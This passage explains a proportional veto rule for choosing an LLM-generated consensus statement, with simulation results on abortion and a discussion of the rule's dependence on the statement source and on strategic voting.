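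The remaining option is a rule for choosing one statement that no group has strong grounds to reject. Gölz and Procaccia, though not Wüthrich, proposed such a rule with Jay Chooi and two other colleagues in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. They point out that generative social choice can protect minorities without finding common ground in any single statement. Their rule is based on the economist Hervé Moulin's idea of the proportional veto core, in which every group has a veto in proportion to its size.

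A group can veto a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the possible statements to it. For 30% of voters, that share has to be more than 70%. In general, a group *T* among *n* voters can block a statement if its members all prefer a set of statements *S* to it, and

share of *S* > 1 − |*T*|/*n* + *ε*.

The share of *S* is the probability that a chosen source, such as an LLM, produces a statement from *S*. The tolerance *ε* makes vetoes slightly harder. Without it, groups might be able to veto every statement when there are infinitely many.

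Chooi and colleagues illustrate the rule with an LLM that produces a neutral statement 99% of the time and a statement insulting a minority the other 1%. If the minority is 2% of voters, it can block the insult when *ε* is zero, because its members prefer 99% of the LLM's statements to the insult and a group of that size needs to prefer more than 98%. The Habermas machine, an LLM tool that drafts statements of common ground for groups, uses the Schulze voting rule. Under that rule, a slight majority that prefers the insult can make it win if voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable.

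In principle, a simple algorithm can find a suitable statement. It collects statements from the source, repeatedly picks a voter at random and removes that voter's least favorite, and returns the last statement left. The number of statements it needs doesn't depend on the size of the population, but for a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, it is about 10,800, far more than anyone could compare.

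Much smaller samples were enough in simulations. Chooi and colleagues had an LLM play 100 voters with invented biographies, write a statement for each and rank all the statements. They then tested several methods of finding common ground, giving each access to only 20 voters and, if it used existing statements, 20 of those statements. The table gives average results for abortion, measured by the smallest *ε* at which nobody can veto the chosen statement (lower is better).

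| Method | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| LLM given only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| LLM given the topic, statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
| LLM given the topic and voters' biographies | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

The LLM wrote good compromises for mixed voters even when it had only the topic, but its compromises for conservative voters did worse than a random statement unless it had the voters' biographies. The voters were simulated, so these results may not apply to real people. Still, they are a reason not to let a company's model draft a compromise for a population it has little information about.

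The veto rule has a weakness too, because its result depends on where the statements come from. Suppose 90% of an LLM's statements lean one way, 20% of voters prefer all of those to the rest, and the other 80% of voters prefer the rest. With no tolerance, the 20% can block every statement the majority likes, because they need to prefer more than 80% of the statements to it and they prefer 90%. The majority cannot do the same, because it needs more than 20% of the statements and has only 10%. Chooi and colleagues say that the source must be broadly acceptable to the voters. A company that used its own model as the source could tilt the outcome without changing any votes.

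Strategic voting is a further concern, especially if interest groups take part. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which studies several rules for blocking unacceptable outcomes, assumes that voters answer truthfully and leaves open how well the rules would work if they didn't.

The source could be made fairer by drawing statements from the perspectives of randomly chosen voters, as Chooi and colleagues did in their simulations. In the example above, 80% of the statements would then come from the majority's side, and the majority could block the rest. If the 20% all ranked the statements the same way, they could block only the quarter of the majority's statements that they liked least. On a slate of five, that 20% would be enough people to claim a statement of their own.
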